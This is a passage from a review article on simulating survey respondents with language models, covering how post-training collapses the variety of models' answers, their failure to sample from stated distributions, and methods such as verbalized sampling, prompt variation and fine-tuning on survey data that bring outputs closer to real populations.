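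A simulated poll needs draws from each group's range of answers, not a best guess for each person. Ku and colleagues included the population's overall answer shares in the prompt, which showed the models how much people disagree. The averages hide some large differences between questions. On whether a strong leader who can ignore parliament would be good, the models' answers had only 32% to 46% of the variation found among real voters. On Taiwan's independence, two models' answers varied more than real voters' answers did.

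They also tested whether safety training causes the collapse, by disabling the models' tendency to refuse requests. The share of variation kept rose from 85% to 90% in one model but fell from 84% to 76% in another and from 67% to 45% in the third. The effect of safety training on variation therefore differs between models.

### Whether whole respondents look real

A simulated sample could match the real percentages and variation on every question and still combine answers in ways that real people don't. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated in the simulated sample, and compared the pattern with the real one. For the ethical questions, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.57 with separate sessions and 0.69 with a single prompt. For questions about immigration, it was 0.28 and 0.42. Random resamples of the real respondents gave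 correlations of almost exactly 1.

Putting all the questions in one prompt helped overall, but it could make simulated people's answers too consistent. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one answer determines the other), the association between views on casual sex and on sex outside marriage was 0.40 among real people and 0.88 in the single-prompt simulation.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* looks at complete sets of answers instead of pairs of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko took 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies, and treated each respondent as a list of 100 answers. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. If none of the questions had ordered options, two people who disagreed on 20 of the 100 would be 0.20 apart.

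For each real respondent, the researchers found the nearest simulated one with the same demographic description. They took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a simulated neighbour, and divided it by the same figure for other real respondents:

respondent coverage gap = D₉₅(real to simulated) / D₉₅(real to other real)

If 95% of real people have another real person within 0.30, but the nearest simulated person can be up to 0.36 away, the gap is 0.36/0.30, or 1.2. A simulated sample as realistic as a second sample of real people would have a gap of 1.

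| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's shares corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Other real respondents | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Independent draws pick each answer from the real shares for that group and ignore the person's other answers, so they can easily produce someone who strongly supports both parties. Every language model still did worse than these independent draws in the main tests. Correcting the models' percentages question by question brought them slightly below independent draws, but they remained well behind the copula, a statistical method that also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is correlated.

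The comparison is uneven because the statistical methods used answers from the same people they were tested on, while the language models had only descriptions. Independent draws are no use to someone who hasn't already done the survey, but they set a low standard for realism because they ignore the connections between a person's opinions.

The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people clustered around typical sets of answers, so unusual real people had no close match. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano tended to produce combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Generating more simulated people narrowed the gaps only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent draws had reached 1.00.

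The main tests showed the model up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers before each question. Showing all the earlier answers instead reduced the gap in every case, and two of the 12 combinations of model and survey then clearly beat independent draws. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did slightly better than independent draws on the election survey, but no setting beat the copula.

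A simpler existing score would have missed this problem. It compares how answers to different questions rise and fall together across demographic groups, but does not measure how one person's answers combine. Independent draws therefore scored 0.994 on it, almost the same as real data at 0.995.

### Predicting a person's other answers

Ku and colleagues tested how well models predict individuals' answers, using a 2024 survey of 1,206 Taiwanese voters. They gave each model a real person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, along with the distribution of answers in the population, and had it predict that person's answers to 14 other questions.

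| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Statistical model using demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest using demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues regard the 6-point gap between the language models and the random forest as small, because the random forest learned from about 960 other respondents while the language models needed no examples from the survey. The best model's gain over always choosing the most common answer is also small, at 5.5 points.

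The models did best on opinions closely tied to party, averaging 67% when asked which party a person thought would do most to improve welfare. They did worst at placing a person on a scale from 0 to 10 between independence for Taiwan and unification with China, averaging 23%, compared with 56% for the random forest.

Predicting people's answers from demographics alone was less than half a point better than always guessing the most common answer. Age, education and similar details are therefore weak predictors of a person's opinions, and it would be unfair to expect a silicon sample based on them to match individuals. Lam and colleagues report that their simulated Singaporeans gave the same answer as the matching real person about 40% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two real people with the same description agree.

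Giving a model more detailed information about a person can help it predict their survey answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with real people. The models predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is the strongest result in favour of simulating individuals, though it requires interviewing them first. Park and colleagues caution that a model can predict each person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the sample.

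## Asking models for repeated draws from a known distribution

When a simulated survey comes out wrong, the model may have learned the wrong share for each answer, or it may have learned the right shares but failed to reproduce them. Researchers can tell these apart by stating the distribution in the prompt, for example by asking for A with 70% probability and B with 30%. The model then doesn't need any information about the public, so a large error must come from how it turns a distribution into draws.

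### A 70/30 split that comes back as 100/0

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It used 200 separate calls for each target, each asking for one answer at temperature 1.

| Requested | Returned | TV distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time | 0 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 100% A | 0.30 |
| Three answers at 50%, 30% and 20% | 98% the first answer | 0.48 |
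| Half 1, half 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% 1 | 0.50 |
| Five answers at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | 100% the first answer | 0.60 |
| Equal shares of 1 to 5 | 94% a single number | 0.74 |

The request did affect the output. When Jang and colleagues swapped the shares so that B had 70%, GPT-4o answered B all 200 times. It also avoided 2, 3 and 4 as instructed, but did not split its answers evenly between 1 and 5 as requested. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that models can correctly repeat a probability from the prompt and still fail to sample according to it.

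Changing the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In a 70/30 split, the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 0.85. In GPT-4o they differed by 14.75, so it would answer B about once in 2.5 million draws. When the prompt didn't state the shares, the difference was only 6.5, so stating them made the collapse worse.

Temperature divides this difference, so bringing it back to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, and B would still appear only about once in 1,600 draws at that setting. A temperature of 17 would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens nearly as likely as A and B, so most of the output would probably be gibberish.

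### Random numbers

GPT-4o also repeats a few answers when asked for something random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. Its 200 answers included only 15 different numbers, while 200 uniform random draws would include about 87. It chose 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

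Because of this weakness, a method that should work in principle also fails. The researchers told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer. For a 70/30 split, it should answer A if the number is below 0.70 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly, but all its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

Researchers have tested models on random numbers since 2023, according to a history in *FLIPS* (2026). Models favour certain answers to everyday requests as well as certain numbers. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. When Gemma 3 is asked to name a city, four cities make up 75% of its answers.

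Some preferences depend more on the prompt than on the answers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to choose with equal probability from "left, right, up, down, fire". The models favoured "up", but switched to "left" and "right" when the researchers moved those words to the middle of the list. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that the bias of simulated coin flips varied with how the prompt phrased the probability in all four models it tested.

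### Newer models

GPT-4o, released in 2024, is old by current standards, but Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other assistants, most of them newer, though none is its developer's latest. The table gives the number from 1 to 100 that each model picked most often and its average TV distance over five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, equal shares of 1 to 5, and two uneven splits between five answers. On these targets, a program that gave the most likely answer every time, sticking to one if several tied, would average 0.54. A program that chose evenly among the options, whatever the requested distribution, would average 0.18.

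| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Average TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 collapsed the least. In one run, it gave the more likely answer 77% of the time when the target was 70%. Its average error was still larger than that of a program that ignores the request.

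Other tests of recent models had similar results. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate calls each. Ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the other passed on only one. The test is strict. A model that gave an answer 74% of the time instead of 70% would fail, though an error of 4 points would be good for a silicon sample. But on a 70/30 split, seven of the 11 models were off by about 30 points, as would be expected if they nearly always gave the more likely answer.

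To show how a predictable model could cause trouble, Gu, De and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the guard inspects each server would succeed 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard, but 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

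A model can also get the proportions wrong without collapsing. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe people wearing coats, with gender and ethnicity in the same proportions as in US census figures. About half the people should have been women, but the share was 25% for GPT-4o and 97% for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%, and 33.5% of the people it described were Asian, against a target of 6.5%. Its TV distance for ethnicity was 0.39. Qwen3 32B matched the ethnicity targets more closely, with a TV distance of 0.07, but 71% of the people it described were women.

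The collapse extends to opinion questions. Jang and colleagues combined 20 questions from Pew surveys with five descriptions of people and asked GPT-4o each combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations the answer never changed, and in 80 a single answer made up more than 90% of the draws. A silicon sample should vary as much as all the people who fit each description, even though any one of them would usually repeat an answer.

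### Before and after post-training

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find out whether post-training causes the collapse. The table shows total variation (TV) distances from the target distribution. The averages also include results for a fair coin.

| Target | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, tuned | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Qwen2.5 7B, tuned |
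|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Equal shares of 1 to 5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Average of five targets | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned version had the larger average error in all three families. The tuned Qwen's average error of 0.54 is what complete collapse would produce. The tuned Llama did better than its base model only on the 70/30 split.

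The base models weren't good at the task either. Jang and colleagues count a TV distance above 0.20 as a failure, and all three models failed on both uneven five-way splits. Their average distances were also slightly worse than the 0.18 that a program would get by choosing evenly whatever the request. Much of their advantage over the tuned models may therefore come from spreading their answers out rather than from following the stated shares. But all three did better than an even choice on the 70/30 split, where choosing evenly would give a distance of 0.20, and on the 40/10/0/10/40 split, where it would give 0.40.

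For OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, the average error rose at every step.

| Stage | Average TV distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Each stage started from the model the previous stage produced, so these figures don't show how much damage any stage would do alone. The same kind of post-training left a smaller OLMo 2 model's stereotypes largely intact, so a model can keep its associations while its draws become less varied.

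Extra training alone isn't the cause of the tuned Qwen's larger error. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens, but without instruction tuning. Its average error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the tuned one.

Base and tuned models received different prompts, which weakens the comparison between them. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Jang and colleagues showed them three example questions with answers, while the tuned models got an ordinary chat prompt. Another experiment removed this difference by giving every version of a model the same prompt with examples. To make these versions, the researchers calculated how much tuning had changed each of the model's parameters, then added either part of that change or more than the full change to the base model.

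| Share of the tuning change added | OLMo 2, fine-tuned on examples | Qwen2.5, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error grew with the size of the change in both models. In Qwen2.5, the average probability of the top answer rose from 59% with no tuning to 95% with the change scaled to 125%. This is the best evidence that tuning itself makes the draws worse, whatever the format of the prompt.

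The models in these matched pairs all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues could test larger assistants, but could not compare them with the base models they were tuned from, so the effect of tuning on stated distributions is unknown for the largest models.

### Larger base models, games and open questions

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of each, one from Meta and three made with Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the base models came much closer to choosing each number equally often than the tuned models, which strongly favoured 7. The 70-billion-parameter models chose less evenly than the 8-billion-parameter ones, both before and after tuning.

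People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, and it was the base models' most common answer, so a mild preference for it may come from the training text. But a habit learned from people can't easily explain why the preference became so much stronger after tuning.

West and Potts also asked models for ten random numbers at once. The tuned models' overall shares of each number became more even, but mainly because the models avoided repeats. Their sequences most often had no repeats, which would happen by chance only about once in 650 sequences. Truly random sequences most often have three repeats, as did the base models' sequences.

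Being predictable is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probability of each move and chose the best reply. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
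| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu, example answers only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

The base models did best in every column, but still worse than a random player. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or tie than after a loss.

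Tuning can also reduce variety on ordinary questions. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions and grouped answers with similar wording. Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 distinct answers per question as a base model and 3.58 as an assistant. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after.

The size of this effect varies greatly between models. Liu found 7.87 distinct answers for a tuned Mistral 7B. The fully tuned 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model gave 9.31, close to the 9.46 of its base model. The same Tulu model did worst among the small models on both of West and Potts's games, so a model can keep its variety on one task and lose it on another.

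Liu's method also depends on the length of the answers. In a smaller test, the tuned Qwen's average rose from 3.02 distinct answers with a 40-token limit to 8.30 with a 200-token limit, partly because longer texts differ more in wording even when they make the same point. There is also no correct number of distinct answers to these questions. A base model that gives nine different answers to a factual question may be wrong most of the time.

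### Rewards for the best answer

One explanation for collapse is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving the best answer, not for matching a distribution. Training adjusts the model to increase its average reward, which is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the others, the model gets the highest average by always giving it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this objective itself causes the collapse.

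Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the distribution that best balances the reward against the penalty:

new P(answer) = old P(answer) × exp(reward / τ) / Z

Here τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model splits 60/40 between two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. With τ at 0.1 the split becomes 92/8, and with τ at 0.05 it becomes 99/1. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because no probability reaches zero, but a nonzero probability can still be too small for the answer to appear in samples. GPT-4o's probability for B is one in 2.5 million, so nobody would see B in a normal number of draws.

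Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks by measuring how much 16 outputs per prompt differed in meaning. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even without a penalty. One possible reason is that many different outputs could earn the same reward, which removes the pressure to choose one. These versions were also much less capable than the full assistants, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 80% to 93%.

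### Narrow examples

Collapse can begin before any reward training, when a model learns from example answers. According to public descriptions, the tuned Mistral that Jang and colleagues tested had no preference training, but its average error was more than twice its base model's.

Karouzos and colleagues link this to the variety of the training examples. They compared two versions of Olmo 3. One was trained on examples from two other AI models to reason step by step, and the other was a chat version trained on examples from more sources. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

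| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

At the example stage, the model is still learning the proportions in its text, but that text comes from a few AI models instead of many people. Comparing the chat and reasoning versions doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the chat version started from the reasoning version as it was after the example stage, and then trained on different kinds of tasks. The chat version's examples restored some of the diversity that the reasoning version had lost.

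*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on a repeated pattern of stories featuring the name Elias and a lighthouse. In one open model, they traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Karouzos and colleagues found that some of the lost diversity on mathematics problems was due to fewer wrong answers. When they compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. Questions of opinion have no wrong answers in this sense, so fewer mistakes can't explain a loss of diversity there. On a set of conversations about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's diversity.

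### Raters who prefer typical text

Preference training can also narrow a model's output because of what human raters like. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, and report finding this "typicality bias" in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the evidence as showing that raters tend to prefer the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because the extra raters share it.

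Under the formula for rewards, a mild preference for answers that were already probable could have a large effect. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1 + α/τ, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals τ, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16. If α is five times τ, it becomes more than 99/1.

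This account fits West and Potts's finding that tuned models chose 7 even more often than the base models, which already favored it. But it applies only to training on preferences, so it can't explain collapse that begins with training on example answers.

No single training stage accounts for the loss of variety in every model. Liu found that in Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B, training on example answers and preference training reduced the number of distinct answers by about the same amount, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. In Tulu 3, training on example answers reduced it from 9.46 to 9.02, but the later stages raised it to 9.31. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that outputs can also vary too much, depending on the model and dataset.

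## What brings output closer to the population

Researchers have tried to correct simulated polls by asking models for percentages instead of individual answers, varying the prompt from one call to the next, and training models on known distributions. The results also help show whether a model hasn't learned the right proportions or has learned them but doesn't reproduce them in its answers.

### Asking for percentages

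Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five stated distributions, such as a 70/30 split, and tried ten kinds of prompt on each. Eight requested one answer per call. Some of these included feedback on how far off the model's earlier answers had been, 20 examples in the right proportions, or an instruction to reason step by step. Their average total variation (TV) distances were still between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two prompts requested a list of 20 answers or the percentages themselves, and both averaged 0.03.

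Repeating percentages that are already in the prompt takes little knowledge. The list is more informative, because the model has to turn the percentages into answers. However, the model doesn't draw those answers at random. Their order was almost the same in every list, and for a fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of only one answer, the collapse returned in full.

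Opinion questions are a better test because the prompt doesn't contain the percentages. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew surveys, each with five ordered answers. In an ordinary silicon sample, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, and the pooled answers had an average TV distance of 0.46 from the survey. When a single call asked for the public's percentages instead, without describing any people, the average distance was 0.22. GPT-4o therefore had information about public opinion that its individual answers didn't reflect.

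The mix of simulated people doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers based the descriptions on people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48, not significantly different from 0.46.

The test doesn't show where GPT-4o got its information. The prompt supplied no survey results, but the model may have recalled Pew's published findings, generalised from what people write, or learned how survey answers are usually spread over five options.

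*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a group's opinions from a model: asking for percentages, asking for a list of 30 answers, and reading the model's probabilities for the answer letters, which determine what ordinary sampling would return. The table shows average total variation (TV) distances over American political questions, international questions and a new survey about books.

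| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Probabilities of answer letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Splitting the answers evenly would give a distance of 0.363. Ordinary sampling from GPT-4 would therefore be less accurate than an even split, while its stated percentages were clearly more accurate.

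Part of the gap between lists and percentages could be due to chance, since even 30 answers drawn at random from the true distribution would be at a distance of about 0.12 from it. But if models construct their lists instead of drawing them at random, as Jang and colleagues found, chance explains less of the gap.

The table also overstates what models can do without survey data. It averages two kinds of prompt, one that only named the group and one that also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. Adding the real answers improved the lists of every model except GPT-3.5.

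Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate the percentages for the American questions and the books. The average distance was 0.25 for people and 0.20 for GPT-4. The researchers don't find GPT-4's result encouraging, because people are poor at guessing what the opposing party thinks, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

### Getting individual answers

A single call for percentages yields no individual respondents, so an analyst can't use it to see how answers to different questions are related. The analyst could ask for each group's percentages and then draw answers with a random number generator. These answers would have the right variety, but each would be drawn without using the simulated person's other answers, like the independent draws in Kumagae and Kaneko's study.

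Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which can produce individual answers within a conversation. The prompt asks for several possible responses with a probability for each, and software picks one of them. They argue that this works because a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. If asked for a joke about coffee, the model returns its most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a distribution, which should resemble what the model learned in its original training.

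To check this against ordinary text, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states and give a probability for each, averaged ten trials, and compared the averages with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open web corpus. The KL divergence was 0.12. When they asked for one state at a time, the model kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a prompt can recover proportions from training text. But a KL divergence of 0.12 still allows a TV distance of up to about 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4's training text is also private, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for it. And how often people mention a state is much simpler than what they think of it.

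Verbalized sampling also restored some of the variety lost in post-training. On a poetry task, the base model of Tulu 3 70B had a diversity score of 45%. After preference training, the score was 11% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling. The score measures how much the poems differ from one another, not whether each kind of poem appears in the right proportion.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to polling, using 200 real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Models played the person being persuaded, based on a description of the real participant. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one than ordinary prompts did. Prompted this way, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on 739 similar conversations, although the prompt contained no donation data.

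On the 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between verbalized sampling (0.23) and their own request for percentages (0.22).

### Varying the prompt

Another approach keeps the simulated people but varies how each one is asked the question. Jang and colleagues chose at random among 36 combinations of four answer orders, three question wordings and three ways of placing the person's description in the prompt. The number of calls stayed the same. The table shows average TV distances from the Pew results.

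| Model | Fixed prompt | Varied prompt | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

In a smaller test on 13 questions, changing only the order of the options or only the wording of the question reduced GPT-4o's distance from 0.48 to 0.42. Changing both reduced it to 0.38. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had little effect, as did raising the temperature to 1.5.

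These gains should be interpreted carefully, because adding random noise to a collapsed model would also bring it closer to most surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that randomising the order of options made models spread their answers almost evenly across them. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, which used different questions, an even split had a distance of 0.363, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.36 with varied prompts.

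Jang and colleagues ran three tests to check whether the added variety was just noise. The first compared simulated Democrats with simulated Republicans. Noise would make the two parties more alike, but the number of questions on which they differed significantly rose from 27 to 33 out of 50.

The second test compared these differences with the real ones on 25 questions. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the number of questions where the difference had the right direction rose from 16 (64%) to 19 (76%). This is evidence of real structure, but the second increase is only three questions.

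In the third test, varying the prompt moved the pooled answers of two Qwen models closer to the percentages the same models stated when asked. The answers also ended up closer to those percentages than to an even split. But noise alone could produce both results. Suppose a model states 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for five answers, but always chooses the third. If random choices replace half its answers, the shares become 10%, 10%, 60%, 10% and 10%. The distance from the stated percentages falls from 0.60 to 0.20, which is less than the 0.40 distance from an even split.

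The improvement also depended largely on how much variety the change added: across 20 questions, the increase in variety correlated with the reduction in error at 0.73. Raising the temperature added much less variety but reduced the error by a similar amount per unit of variety. Varied prompts probably bring out some real differences between groups, but much of the gain may come from spreading out answers that were far too concentrated.

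Varying the prompt adds no survey information, so any real structure must come from what the model has already learned. The researchers also asked four small models open questions, such as what the most important problem facing the country is. Rewording the question usually made the answers more varied, but the researchers didn't compare the models' answers with people's.

### Training on survey results

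Prompting can only draw on what a model has already learned. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on survey results. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a question and one group's distribution of answers. The 22 groups include Southerners, Protestants, people on low incomes and political moderates. The researchers trained on 3,229 questions from Pew and tested on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

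As in next-token training, the objective is to reduce a KL divergence, here between the distribution of a group's survey answers and the model's probabilities for the answer letters. If 45% of Southerners chose B, the model should give "B" a probability of 45% after a prompt that mentions the South. Unlike ordinary training text, the survey data represents the public and records which group gave each answer. Matching the whole distribution worked much better than training on each group's most common answer.

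Suh and colleagues measured the results with the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. Lower values are better. The table shows averages over the 22 groups. The OpinionQA questions also come from Pew, but from surveys that were not in the training data.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
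| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The paper reports that distance fell by 32% to 46% on OpinionQA, although the distances it lists for its four models give reductions of 32% to 40%. The improvement is large either way, and it carried over to a survey by another organisation. But even the best model remained about three times as far from the survey as a second sample of real people would be.

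The improvement also extended to groups missing from the training data. SubPOP has no separate results for age groups, yet Llama 2 7B's distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. Some of this drop could come from learning what survey answers look like in general, rather than anything about young people. To check, the researchers asked each model for the opinions of one education group and compared the output with the real answers of another. The fine-tuned model's error grew as the two groups became further apart in education, much as real disagreement does, while the original model's error showed no such pattern.

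Much of the gain may still come from general habits. Three smaller models got 72% to 78% of their total improvement from a random quarter of the training data and improved slowly after that. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to reduce its distance on OpinionQA from 0.096 to 0.07.

This method gives the models new survey information, so its success isn't evidence that they had learned the right proportions from ordinary text. It also predicts the answers to each question separately, for a group defined by a single characteristic. The researchers leave open whether it works for combinations of characteristics, such as young Black Republicans, or for opinions that change over time.

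### Training a model to draw in the right proportions

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to correct the draws themselves. They used reinforcement learning, but instead of rewarding the best answer, they rewarded each answer according to how often it appeared in a group of draws:

reward = 2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other draws)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, but about 90% of the draws are A. Each A then gets a reward of 2 × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.40, and each B gets +0.40. Training makes A less likely and B more likely until the shares are close to the target.

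Giving every draw in the group the same score wouldn't work, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward, which would leave every draw with zero. Rewarding only the direction of the error works for common answers but not for rare ones. With 64 draws per group, an answer with a target of 0.1% would tend to settle at about 1.1%.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small assistant model, on 1,600 prompts. Half described coloured balls in an urn, and half gave the distribution of a country's answers to an opinion question. The next table shows the median TV distance after subtracting the error that a perfect random sampler would make by chance.

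| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New urns | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| New opinion questions | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Interest in books, by group | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions, without stated percentages | 0.31 | 0.11 |

In the first three tests, the prompt stated the target percentages. These results are strong evidence that training can correct much of the error in how a model samples, even on a subject missing from the training data. They don't show whether the model has learned what people think. As with Feldman and colleagues' separate models for each star rating, the analyst has to supply the proportions, and someone who already has them could sample from them exactly with a random number generator.

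The last test is more relevant to polling, because the model had to work out the distribution for itself. But the result combines opinion questions with urns, where the prompt lists the balls and the model only has to count them. The training also included real survey distributions, though for different questions, so the improvement could come from better sampling, new information about surveys, or both.

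Training lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 2.1 percentage points. In a separate experiment on mathematical distributions, the new reward reduced the error on unfamiliar types of distribution by 36%, with almost no loss of general ability. Verbalized sampling reduced the error by at most 12%. This small model's written probabilities were about as inaccurate as its draws, so asking for percentages may help only larger models. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that larger models benefited more.

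### Questions that nobody has surveyed

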